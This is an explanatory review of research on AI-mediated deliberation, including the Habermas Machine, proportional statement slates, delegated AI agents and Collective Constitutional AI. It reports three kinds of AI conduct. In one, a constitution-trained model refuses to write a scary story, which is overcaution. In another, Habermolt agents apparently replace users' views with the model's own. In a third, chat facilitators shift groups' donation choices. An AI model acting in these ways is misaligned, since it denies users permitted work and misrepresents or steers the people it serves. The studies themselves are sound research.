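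Errors in predicted ratings also weaken the theoretical guarantee quickly. In a separate simulation with 60 artificial participants, the researchers knew the true ratings and could add errors. With perfect information, their most thorough algorithm violated BJR in none of 100 trials. It violated BJR in 45 trials when the predicted ratings were off by up to one point and the search for statements had moderate errors, and in all 100 when they doubled the errors.

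The slates are repetitive. For the first birth control dataset, PROSE returned 14 statements. Nine warn against the pill, four recommend it and one is mixed. The last statement is the single word "Disappointing." Two of the favourable statements are "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and the same sentence with "subside" instead of "settle down".

Boehmer and colleagues explain how this happens. PROSE first looks for statements that people would rate very highly. A longer text that suits a whole group often just misses this standard, while a short one that suits part of the group meets it and goes on the slate. PROSE then sets those people aside and lowers the standard. The longer text would now meet it, but it has lost some of its supporters, so another short statement wins and the cycle repeats.

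BJR allows such repetition, but a reader of the 14 statements would have to work out that they express only three or four positions. A slate is supposed to save readers that work. An editor could merge the duplicates. The five-statement version avoids very long lists, but its slates were two to three times the word budget and still left some people with a statement that barely fitted them.

### How well summaries cover minority opinions

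The largest of these tests used far more human judgments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, which contains 3,000 opinions written by Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, rated one summary and compared it with a second. They judged how well the summary represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for making policy.

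A summary of this kind is a single text but not a consensus statement, because it can report disagreement. It is closer to the "agrees on X, disagrees on Y" format than to *m*.

The researchers trained a small language model on 3,600 of these human judgments and used it to score summaries by 18 models. On the remaining 900 judgments, its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best general-purpose model they tried as a judge reached only about 0.20, which is a good reason to distrust scores from judges that nobody has trained or checked on human ratings. Even 0.48 is moderate, and it is hard to know how much better a judge could do, because only one person provided each judgment and nobody measured how far two people with the same opinion would agree.

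The 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.550 and 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1. One point of the original five-point rating equals 0.125 on this scale, so the best and worst models were just over half a rating point apart. Scores improved as models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They asked respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes as a minority. Whichever model wrote them, the summaries represented this minority less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs (roughly two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale) and about 0.02 for AI (roughly one-sixth of a point).

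Their second definition did not depend on what people thought about their own position. Software converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and picked out answers that were unusual compared with others on the same side or the same theme. For most models, these answers also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers instead split the answers at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the results. The random split does not rule out a bias in the judge, which may have learned less about unusual opinions because fewer appeared in its training data and might therefore underrate summaries that cover them.

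The two definitions of a minority pick out mostly different people. On tariffs, only 9% of the people who met at least one definition met both, and on AI only 10% did. One person who felt in the minority wrote, as many others had, that more data was needed to judge the effect of tariffs. Among the unusual answers, one argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race and another described using AI to ferment kombucha, but neither writer felt in the minority.

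For a slate, a bloc is a group of people who want the same thing, and neither of these groups qualifies. People who feel outnumbered may disagree with one another, and few people share any given unusual answer. In the town example, the 15 members of bloc C all want the same thing, though many may not know they are outnumbered. The study therefore shows that summaries tend to leave out isolated views, but it does not measure how well they cover an organised minority of 15%. A slate wouldn't necessarily include isolated views either, since the one person who connected tariffs with race would be far below any reasonable quota.

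### One text and a slate from the same comments

None of these four papers scores a single text and a slate on the same measure. The closest comparison is on the Bowling Green data, from which Blair and Larson produced single texts and Boehmer and colleagues produced slates, each using 41 people's comments. The best single text had a perplexity of 3.29 for the least satisfied participant, where lower is better. The PROSE slate had a mean rating of 3.54 out of 6, where higher is better, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

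Rating both outputs on PROSE's scale would not show which is better, because each person's score for the slate would depend only on the one statement chosen for them, while their score for the consensus statement would depend on a text shared by everyone. The slate would almost always score higher, as it does in the town example, even though the council there is no closer to a decision about the street.

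A fairer test would need at least two measures, one of how well the output as a whole represents people and one of whether an official could act on it. DeliberationBank participants have already answered similar questions about summaries. Researchers could ask the same questions of people who had read either a consensus statement or a slate based on the same comments.

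## Experiments in which a group endorses one statement

The best-known experiments in which people judged machine-written consensus statements tested the Habermas Machine on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Tessler and colleagues collected the data between January and August 2023 and published the results in *Science* in October 2024. The experiments used versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that is now several generations old.

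### How the machine writes a statement

Most groups had five members, who never communicated directly. In about an hour, each group worked through three questions about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took five steps:

1. Each member privately wrote an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A version of Chinchilla, trained further on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly, read the opinions and drafted 16 candidates. A much smaller version predicted how each member would rank them, and the Schulze method picked a winner from the predicted rankings.
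3. The machine repeated this until it had four winners. The members ranked these themselves, and the Schulze method picked one.
4. The members privately criticised that statement. The machine used their critiques to write revised statements in the same way, and the members ranked those too.
5. The members chose between the initial winner and the revised one.

Human mediators sometimes work like this, meeting each side alone before proposing terms to everyone.

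The design grew out of a 2022 system for groups of four or five people, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Its designers tried combining the members' predicted scores by the mean, by max-min, and by a Bernoulli-Nash welfare function, which multiplies the scores and so falls between the other two, but the choice of rule made no reliable difference.

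Having a selection step mattered, since the 2022 system clearly outperformed the same trained model without the final ranking. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the simulated election was the part of the Habermas Machine most responsible for high endorsement. Drafting many texts and predicting who will like them seems to help more than refining the rule that combines the predictions.

The 2022 researchers also checked whether people would endorse any pleasant text. They secretly left some members' opinions out of the input. Those members were more likely to dissent from the statement, so the text did depend on what individuals had written.

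### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received instructions and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

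The machine's lead over amateurs was real but modest. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected people's ratings, but the machine still led in endorsement after the researchers adjusted for it. This experiment had no critique stage, so it compared only first drafts.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated both kinds of statement. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's abstract nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The ratings support that claim only if fairness means keeping the writer's own opinion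 out.

The critiques improved the statements. In three large cohorts, with 1,692 participants in total, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used the critiques to write only some of the statements they then ranked. People ranked the statements based on critiques higher, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

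In all these comparisons, people chose between single texts and were never offered a slate of statements. The results therefore show that a machine can write a good consensus statement, but not that a group would prefer one to a slate.

### Agreement on the text and agreement on the question

Before and after the discussions, participants said how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured *group agreement* as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. Group agreement rose by about eight points on average, which is the rise you would get if one group in five moved from 3–2 to 4–1 and the others didn't change.

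In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, so more than 60% were still not unanimous after settling on a statement. A council that read only the statements could easily miss this. People may endorse a text because they consider the process fair rather than because it matches their view. In the survey after each round, participants said in two-thirds of cases that the final group statement best expressed their current perspective, and in the remaining third they chose the opinion they had written at the start.

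Reading and rating one another's opinions, without seeing any group statement, did not change group agreement among a separate set of 372 participants. Some of the convergence after machine mediation may come from mediation in general, because groups converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's text won.

### Estimating the weight of minority opinions

Tessler and colleagues also tried to measure whose opinions shaped the statements. They used a *text embedding*, which represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers (here 768).

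For each question, they embedded a sentence in favour and a sentence against, for example "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes" and its opposite. They used the line between the two embeddings as a scale and calculated where each member's opinion and each group statement fell along it. They classed members as majority or minority by which side of neutral each had chosen in the survey before the discussion.

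Finally, they used regression to find the mixture of members' positions that best reproduced the position of the group statement. The weights in the mixture add up to 1, and the minority's weight is the sum of its members' weights. They did this separately for each kind of split, such as 4–1 and 3–2, and averaged the results.

Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their weight in the initial statements was 0.29, matching their share, and rose to 0.36 (standard error 0.03) in the revised statements. According to the researchers, the initial statement appeals to the majority, so the minority criticises it and the revision moves towards the minority.

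On a scale where the majority's opinions average +1 and the minority's average −1, this shift moves the text from 0.42 (a minority weight of 0.29) to 0.28 (a minority weight of 0.36). The revised text gives the minority more than its share but is still closer to the majority's average opinion.

The measure is fairly rough. Positions on the scale had a correlation of 0.64 with people's own ratings of how far they agreed, and so accounted for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues called the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ideas and framings that are more than a mixture of the original opinions. The measure also may not distinguish a compromise from a vague text. In the main street example, the compromise *m* and the bland *v* would probably both land between "close the street" and "keep it open", although only *m* gives the shopkeepers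 anything they asked for.

Although the revisions brought the text closer to the minority, the discussion as a whole moved people's opinions more towards the majority than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

### Why an average is not a guarantee

Because these weights are averages, Chooi and colleagues do not accept them as a guarantee for any particular group. Minorities could have an average weight of about 0.36 if their weight were 0.54 in two-thirds of the groups and zero in the rest.

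In a group of five, three members who share a favourite decide the winner under the Schulze method, so the minority can influence the result only through the drafts and the machine's response to critiques. Both seem to have worked well in most of these experiments, but neither guarantees two outvoted members any influence. An organiser could at least check each case by publishing how the minority rated the final text, which takes no extra work because members rate the statements anyway.

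### Larger groups and merging table by table

The experiments never involved more than five people at a time, but public consultations can involve hundreds or thousands. Reading capacity is no longer the main obstacle, since Tessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that a model of the time, Gemini 1.5, could already process a thousand opinions at once. The bigger risks are the short, bland statements they later warned about and the difficulty of checking a text based on 1,000 opinions. For instance, a reader could not easily tell whether the model had invented some of the opinions.

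As a remedy, Tessler and colleagues proposed in 2026 that statements be merged in layers. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine first writes a statement for each table, much as it did in the experiments. It then treats the statements from each set of ten tables as if they were ten people's opinions and searches them for common ground, which reduces 100 statements to ten. A third round reduces the ten to one. Residents can inspect the text at every level to see where a point appeared or disappeared.

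Nobody has yet shown that this works, and the authors ask for tests in real settings. The final statement will represent minorities in proportion if every round does, but if each round cuts their weight by a fifth, only about half of it will be left after three rounds. Minorities fare worst when each round adopts the majority's side. Suppose 40% of the residents want to keep the street open and they sit down at random. They would outnumber everyone else at only about 17% of the tables, and their position would rarely survive the second round.

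There is some reason to expect layered merging to lose minority views. The summaries tested in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* already represented minorities less well than everyone else, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes that minority viewpoints are also often underrepresented in the text that models learn from. Layered merging condenses text 111 separate times. The critique stage might correct the losses, as it did in groups of five, but it is less obvious who would write the critiques in the later rounds. Either the ten residents at a table would have to agree on their objections, or each of them would have to comment on a text that covers 100 or 1,000 people.

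Publishing the 100 table statements would not amount to a slate either. Random seating mixes the blocs, so a bloc of 15% would usually have one or two people at each table, and most tables would produce a similar compromise.

### Persuasion by the text

Convergence is less reassuring if it happened because the machine's text persuaded people. Tessler and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They first checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority also moved further towards it, and found no relationship.

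The second test used a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits people for such assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. No expert witnesses took part. Endorsement was about as high as in the earlier samples, and group agreement rose again.

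Because all the groups had the same questions, the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
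| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strongest for prisons and asylum. Views on Brexit did not change.

On asylum, a minority position became a narrow majority after a short discussion. The same model mediated every group's discussion, so the researchers tested whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side were more likely to move toward that side. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant (0.11, standard error 0.07), and they concluded that bias in the model did not drive the shifts. A test of this size could still have missed a small effect.

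The test also covers only one kind of influence. A text can persuade people by introducing an argument that nobody had made, even if its overall position is balanced. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government find non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which none of the five participants had suggested. Four of them ended up against fining people who don't vote, and one still dissented. Proposing a compromise that nobody had thought of is one of the main reasons to use a language model, so organisers can't simply forbid it. They could mark which points came from the model and let people object to those separately.

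The concern remains with newer models. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 879 people who met in groups of three to divide a real donation budget among charities in five-minute discussions. The models facilitated the live chat rather than writing a statement for the group to endorse. In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, some discussions had a facilitator based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and others had none.

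The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but the median group already scored 100 out of 100 after talking, which left little room for improvement. It did affect how groups divided the money. Groups whose facilitator asked questions and challenged weak reasoning gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator, and groups whose facilitator mainly summarised gave it 3.8 points less. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them. They had not designed the experiment to measure such shifts, so the exact figures need confirmation.

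Participants mostly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although they did not share speaking turns more evenly than before. People's approval of a process is therefore weak evidence that it treated them equally or did not influence their decision. The same caution applies to the high endorsement of the Habermas Machine's statements.

### Habermolt and delegated deliberation

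Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a public platform that is a direct successor to the Habermas Machine and removes most of the human effort. Each user has an AI agent that learns their views through an interview and stores them in a written profile. The agent can then join discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method picks a single winner, as in the original machine. The reason for this approach, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, is that ordinary AI mediation can represent only the people who show up.

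By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Deliberations have no fixed end, so the winner can change whenever someone adds a statement. Agents that have already voted may not look at the new statement for some time. Until they do, the software places it in the middle of their rankings, so the current "consensus" can depend partly on rankings the agents did not choose.

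The agents' opinions were also suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from stored profiles averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who completed one may differ from other users. But longer profiles did not make the agents' opinions more distinctive either. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic is replacing the user's.

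If so, the agents agree partly because they run on the same model. This would also affect a slate, since a bloc cannot get its own statement if its agents all write the same moderate paragraph.

Users can correct their agents, and a weekly email shows them their agent's action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents on the platform had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or they may just as easily never have looked. Correcting the profile changes only what the agent writes in future. The opinions it has already submitted still count towards the consensus statements of earlier deliberations unless the user finds and edits each one.

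## A survey trial of a five-statement slate

On 8 and 9 August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed US residents about abortion policy in the main trial in which people judged a slate. The system wrote five statements from the views of one sample of 100 people, and a new sample of 100 rated the result. Fish and colleagues had earlier tried the method on a question about chatbot personalization.

Both samples came from Prolific, a platform where people take surveys for pay. The researchers matched the samples to the US population by gender and 2020 presidential vote, including non-voters, but not by age. Only 7% of the raters were 55 or older, compared with about 31% of the population. The researchers recruited 110 people for each survey so that they could drop careless answers and answers written by chatbots, such as one that contained the words "You've hit the Free plan limit for GPT-4o".

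Participants in the first sample answered four open questions, including ones about where their beliefs came from and which situations left them unsure. They then summed up their position in three sentences and rated five example statements, which GPT-4o had written without seeing anyone's answers. The median participant took 26 minutes.

The greedy process then built the slate. For each cluster of like-minded people, GPT-4o was instructed to satisfy the least satisfied member, leave out anything on which members fundamentally disagreed, and write in the voice of one imaginary person without mentioning that opinions vary. Each text was therefore a consensus statement for ten or twenty people who already thought alike.

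### The five statements

Three of the statements are clearly pro-choice and hard to tell apart. All three say that abortion should be legal and that the woman should decide. The fourth says that abortion is morally wrong and should be illegal in most cases.

The last statement expresses unease about abortion. It rejects abortion as birth control, supports keeping it legal when the mother's life is in danger or early on after rape or incest, and calls for more education to prevent unwanted pregnancies. Fish and colleagues class it as moderate because it takes no position on other cases. But an official could easily read it as a ban with exceptions, which is also what the fourth statement proposes. This ambiguity is a weakness because the statement is meant to explain what a fifth of the public wants.

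To check the proportions, the researchers assigned each member of the first sample to the example statement they had rated highest, dividing people with tied top ratings between the tied statements. About 60 preferred one of the two pro-choice examples, which fits three places out of five. Another 17 preferred to allow abortion only in cases such as rape or danger to life, and 15 wanted it to be illegal. The remaining eight favoured legal abortion in the first trimester and restrictions afterwards, a position that no statement in the slate represents.

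The quota was 20, so BJR did not entitle those eight people to a statement, nor the groups of 15 and 17. The last two places had to cover these 40 people, who had three different favourites, much as blocs B and C had to share in the town example.

### Results and the single-prompt baseline

For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers from the first sample and asked it in a single prompt for five different beliefs, each worded so that as many people as possible would agree. The second sample rated all ten statements in random order, without knowing which slate each came from. For each slate, the researchers then divided the raters into five blocs of 20, one per statement, to maximize the mean rating that raters gave their assigned statements.

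| | Full process | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People captured "exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| People captured "excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| People captured less than "well" (below 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Largest dissatisfied coalition (20 would violate BJR) | 5 | 9 |

Of 100 people, 84 felt that the full process's slate captured their views "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for the single prompt. The mean ratings differ by only 0.16 points, and Fish and colleagues report no test of whether that difference could be due to chance. Most of the high score evidently did not depend on the elaborate process.

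The two slates differ more in content than in score.

| Position | Statements from full process | Statements from single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly legal | 3 | 2 |
| Legal up to a certain point in the pregnancy | 0 | 1 |
| Uneasy, but legal in cases of hardship | 1 | 0 |
| Illegal with exceptions | 1 | 1 |
| Illegal in all cases | 0 | 1 |

The single prompt did not ask for proportions, and its slate gives the broadly pro-choice position two of its five places, although about 60% of the first sample held that position. But the slate shows four distinct positions, while the one from the full process shows at most three. A reader who wants to know the range of opinion would learn more from the single-prompt slate, especially with the number of supporters printed beside each statement.

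The last row of the results table comes from a check for BJR violations. For each slate, the researchers treated the other slate's statements as alternatives and looked for the largest coalition with a complaint under BJR's common threshold. The largest coalition against the full process's slate had five people, who felt "exceptionally" captured by the call for a total ban, while the largest against the single-prompt slate had nine, who felt the same way about one of the pro-choice statements.

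Both numbers are well below 20, but the check tried only five of the many possible alternatives to each slate. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot settle whether the slates satisfy the criterion. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements together with the slate, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation. This would also let the people who supplied the views see the statements based on them, which oddly never happened in the trial.

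### What a mean of 5.31 measures

The researchers assigned people to statements after seeing their ratings, so each person's score is close to the highest of their five ratings, and this alone produces high scores. If people had rated the statements at random, with every level from 0 to 6 equally likely, the highest of their five ratings would have averaged 5.27, and 81% would have rated at least one statement "excellently" or better. Dividing people into equal blocs would lower these figures only slightly.

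Real people did not answer at random. For example, the 20 people assigned to the pro-life statement were very critical of all three pro-choice statements. People also rated the three pro-choice statements similarly, so they effectively had about three statements to choose from. With three random ratings, the average highest rating is 4.7 and the share is 64%. The slate did better than that, but 5.31 is less impressive than it first looks. Comparing the slate with the single-prompt slate is more informative because both had the same advantage.

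The survey question was, "How well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" According to the instructions, an ideal summary would perfectly capture all of a person's thoughts and feelings, include their reasons, and be concrete and actionable. Each rating therefore combines accuracy with a little of what a decision-maker needs, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

The survey asked how well a statement captured people's views, not whether they would accept it as the outcome, and the answers to those two questions could be very different. Someone who wants no legal limits on abortion might say that a law with a time limit captures their view "poorly", but still accept it if the likely alternative was a ban. Someone assigned to the pro-life statement might say it captures their view "exceptionally" and refuse to accept any law based on the other four.

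### How one of the ten statements would have done alone

The mean rating over all ten statements and all 100 raters was 2.74, a little below "well", so the best single statement must have averaged at least 2.74. Fish and colleagues show the ratings for individual statements only as small histograms, without means, but readers can calculate the means from their public dataset.

Suppose the 60 people assigned to the three pro-choice statements would rate any one of them at about 5.3, and the other 40 would rate it between 0 and 2. That statement's mean rating would then be roughly 3.2 to 4.0, well below the slate's 5.31.

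This comparison is unfair to consensus statements, because nobody wrote any of the ten as a compromise. Choosing the best of them is like giving the town's council *a* because nobody drafted *m*. The closest to a compromise is the single-prompt statement that calls for "a middle ground" and would allow abortion up to a certain point in the pregnancy. The similar example about the first trimester was the favourite of only eight people in the first sample, but that is little evidence of how many others could live with it, as with *m* in the town example.

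There is some evidence that the model could have written a compromise on abortion. In a separate test, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of four from the first sample and used the same writing prompt for each. They compared the model's text with the four members' own statements by the lowest rating each text would get from anyone in the group. The model's text beat all four in 61.1% of groups, compared with the 20% expected if it were no better than a member's own. When the researchers kept the best of four drafts, the figure rose to 79.0%.

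GPT-4o predicted all the ratings in this test, and results for compromises among four people may not hold for 100. The compromise did better than one side's own text, but that does not mean anyone would like it. Two people with opposite views will usually give each other's statements very low ratings, so a compromise can win this comparison even if its lowest rating is "poorly".

### Why the scores do not compare with the Habermas Machine's

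The 84% for the slate and the 56% for the Habermas Machine measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The 84% is the share of people who gave a high rating to their assigned statement. The 56% is how often participants in the experiments by Tessler and colleagues preferred the machine's text to a human mediator's, which they could do while disliking both.

| | Abortion trial | Habermas Machine experiments |
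|---|---|---|
| Who judged the text | People who had not contributed to it | The people whose opinions went into it |
| What they judged it on | How well it captured their own view | Preference and endorsement as a group statement |
| Texts behind each person's score | The best fit out of five, within equal blocs | One text for everyone |
| People covered by the output | 100 | Usually five |
| Chance to ask for changes | None | One round of critiques in most experiments |

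Most of these differences affect the results in a known direction. Offering people five statements to choose from and asking about their own views both raise the slate's score. The critiques and small groups help the Habermas Machine. The size of each effect is unknown, so no simple correction would make the results comparable.

Fish and colleagues had the same problem when they compared their writing prompt with the machine's 2022 predecessor. In their groups of four, a member's average rating for three of the model's texts exceeded their average for the other members' statements 87.2% of the time, compared with 78% for the predecessor. Both figures concern single texts for groups of about the same size, but Fish and colleagues warn that the comparison is not on equal terms. Their figure came from predicted ratings, while the predecessor's came from real ones. The earlier team had also picked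 each text as the best of 16 drafts, covered many policy questions, and discarded a third of its participants for inconsistent ratings.

### A test that would compare the formats

A direct test would have the same participants judge both formats, with the same model writing them. It could work like this:

1. Participants write their views on a question that some public body is about to decide.
2. One model drafts a single pool of statements, some for like-minded clusters and some for mixed groups, and predicts how everyone would rate them.
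3. The greedy process picks a slate from the pool, and a voting rule picks one consensus statement from it.
4. Every participant reads both outputs in random order, with the size of each bloc printed beside the slate.
5. Participants rate each output for accuracy and for acceptability.

Without a shared pool, a difference between the formats might only reflect better drafting. Existing software comes close to producing both formats from one pool. Tessler and colleagues note that designers can change the Habermas Machine's voting rule without changing the rest of the system, and that it could show several top candidates instead of one. Those candidates would not make a proportional slate, however, because the same majority could favour all of them.

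Organisers should use the predicted ratings to assign each person a statement before they read any, which would remove the advantage of choosing the best of five afterwards. They should also control for length, because five three-sentence statements give people more text in which to find their own views than one does.

Assessing whether a slate accurately represents people's views requires at least two questions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns AI answers that include several viewpoints, uses two. Its benchmark's original prompt has a judge model estimate whether a user would feel that the *entire* response represented their view. A modified prompt gives credit if the response merely *includes* that view. A slate that contains a pro-life and a pro-choice statement would do badly on the first question and well on the second. The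 abortion trial avoided this issue by showing one statement at a time, so nobody judged the slate as a whole.

*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) offers a usable scale for acceptability. Its participants read two people's accounts of how welcoming or safe their neighbourhoods felt, took one person's side, and rated the acceptability of four suggested compromises from 1 to 100. They also rated the other person's own suggestion, a useful baseline because a compromise should be more acceptable than the opponent's proposal. In a test of the two formats, people should rate the outcome for themselves rather than on behalf of someone else.

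A slate contains no decision, so it is harder to say what accepting one would mean. One solution is to have officials read one of the two outputs and make a decision. Participants would then rate the decisions, so both formats would be judged on the same kind of outcome. The decisions would also show whether a slate leads officials to compromise or to side with the largest bloc.

The people on the losing side matter most here. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) studies "losers' consent", people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them. Some participants were interviewed by an AI and returned a week later to vote on proposals for improving workers' lives, alongside new recruits who had not been interviewed. A test of the two formats could use the same comparison to find out whether people accept a loss more readily because of the text they read or because someone asked for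 their views.

Zaghouani argues that endorsement is not enough to judge such systems, because participants must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a text represents them. The researchers could ask contributors to find the passage that reflects their answer and mark any mistakes in it. This should be easier with a slate if the organisers tell people which bloc they belong to. With one text for 100 people, many might find nothing they recognise as theirs.

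The later trial closest in design is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), in which the same people tried three processes for giving input on AI policy. It did not compare kinds of output, but participants changed their policy preferences in response to every process, and did so more after a direct discussion than after the process with AI agents. If reading a consensus statement also changes people's opinions, it could affect how they then rate a slate, so a direct test of the two formats should ask for their opinions again between the two readings.

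Participants also preferred representatives who argued more assertively on their behalf. A bloc's own statement expresses its views more assertively than any compromise can. If researchers measure only satisfaction, the slate may score higher than a consensus statement for that reason alone.

Running the whole test with simulated participants would be cheaper, but they would be a poor substitute for real ones. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents that began from each participant's initial answer. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how Shao counted people who never spoke, and the agent groups agreed more often than the human groups did. When the agents used a reasoning mode on a reworded puzzle, they agreed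 almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. A simulated test of the two formats could therefore make it look as if people would accept a single statement that they would actually reject.

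## Exercises in writing rules for AI systems

A slate can hold five conflicting statements about how chatbots should behave, but a chatbot gives one reply to each message, so its default behaviour has to follow one workable set of principles. Suppose one bloc wants the chatbot to condemn unethical requests and another wants it to stay neutral. Participants can bargain, a voting rule can drop one or both principles, or drafters can write a compromise. If nobody settles the conflict, both principles go into training and the model resolves it reply by reply, in ways that are hard to predict.

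AI companies and researchers have run several exercises in writing such rules since 2023. They differ mainly in who or what settles the conflicts.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the US public to propose principles for an AI constitution, then trained a model on the result. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues say they believe it was the first language model trained on principles from a collective public process.

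The principles in such a constitution are short instructions, like "Choose the response that least invades privacy." During training, an AI model uses these instructions to choose between two possible responses, and the chatbot learns from those choices.

The sample matched US adults by age, gender, income and region. It included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. The filter excluded people who had paid little attention to AI, although they may well use chatbots later.

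Participants voted in a version of Polis that made them cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. The researchers supplied 21 opening statements, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as keeping the AI up to date with the news, which left 275 statements. The software found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, although the paper gives the number of participants as 1,002.)

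The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' approval rates together. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic already used, then took the highest-scoring public statements until those contained 95 ideas too. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar so that the training method would work without changes and the models could be compared fairly. The resulting cutoff was a score of 0.723. With two groups, that means about 85% approval in each, or 72% in one if the other is unanimous.

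This standard is demanding, but it came from the length of Anthropic's own constitution rather than from any view about how much support a rule should have. If that document had been longer, statements that were more divisive would have qualified.

### What the score kept out

Two of the failed statements were direct opposites. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the constitution includes no position on the question.

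Both of these statements came from the researchers' opening list, not from participants. The list included eight statements that the researchers had marked as potentially controversial. Only one of the eight, against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart among the 75 principles in the final text. Statements about free speech, historical injustices, marginalised communities and support for democracy have no close counterpart. The public constitution consists largely of the uncontroversial principles that remained, such as being honest, respectful, unbiased and easy to understand.

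Some of the remaining principles conflicted despite their broad approval. Under the constitution, the model should be as helpful and creative as possible, but also the "least scary". When the researchers asked the trained model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The researchers attribute the refusal to the principle about being scary. Participants who approved that principle were not asked what they had in mind, which may have been threatening chatbots rather than ghost stories.

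Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included each principle independently and left the model to handle the trade-offs. They also considered keeping every statement and training more often on the higher-scoring ones. That would have kept some minority positions, but it would also have trained the model towards opposite principles at different times, much like a lottery over statements. A user would still get one reply and could not tell which principle had shaped it.

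### How the trained model compared

The two models differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public constitution and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful but saw a small difference in harm, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

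The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test. It was also more likely to answer contested questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to take a view.

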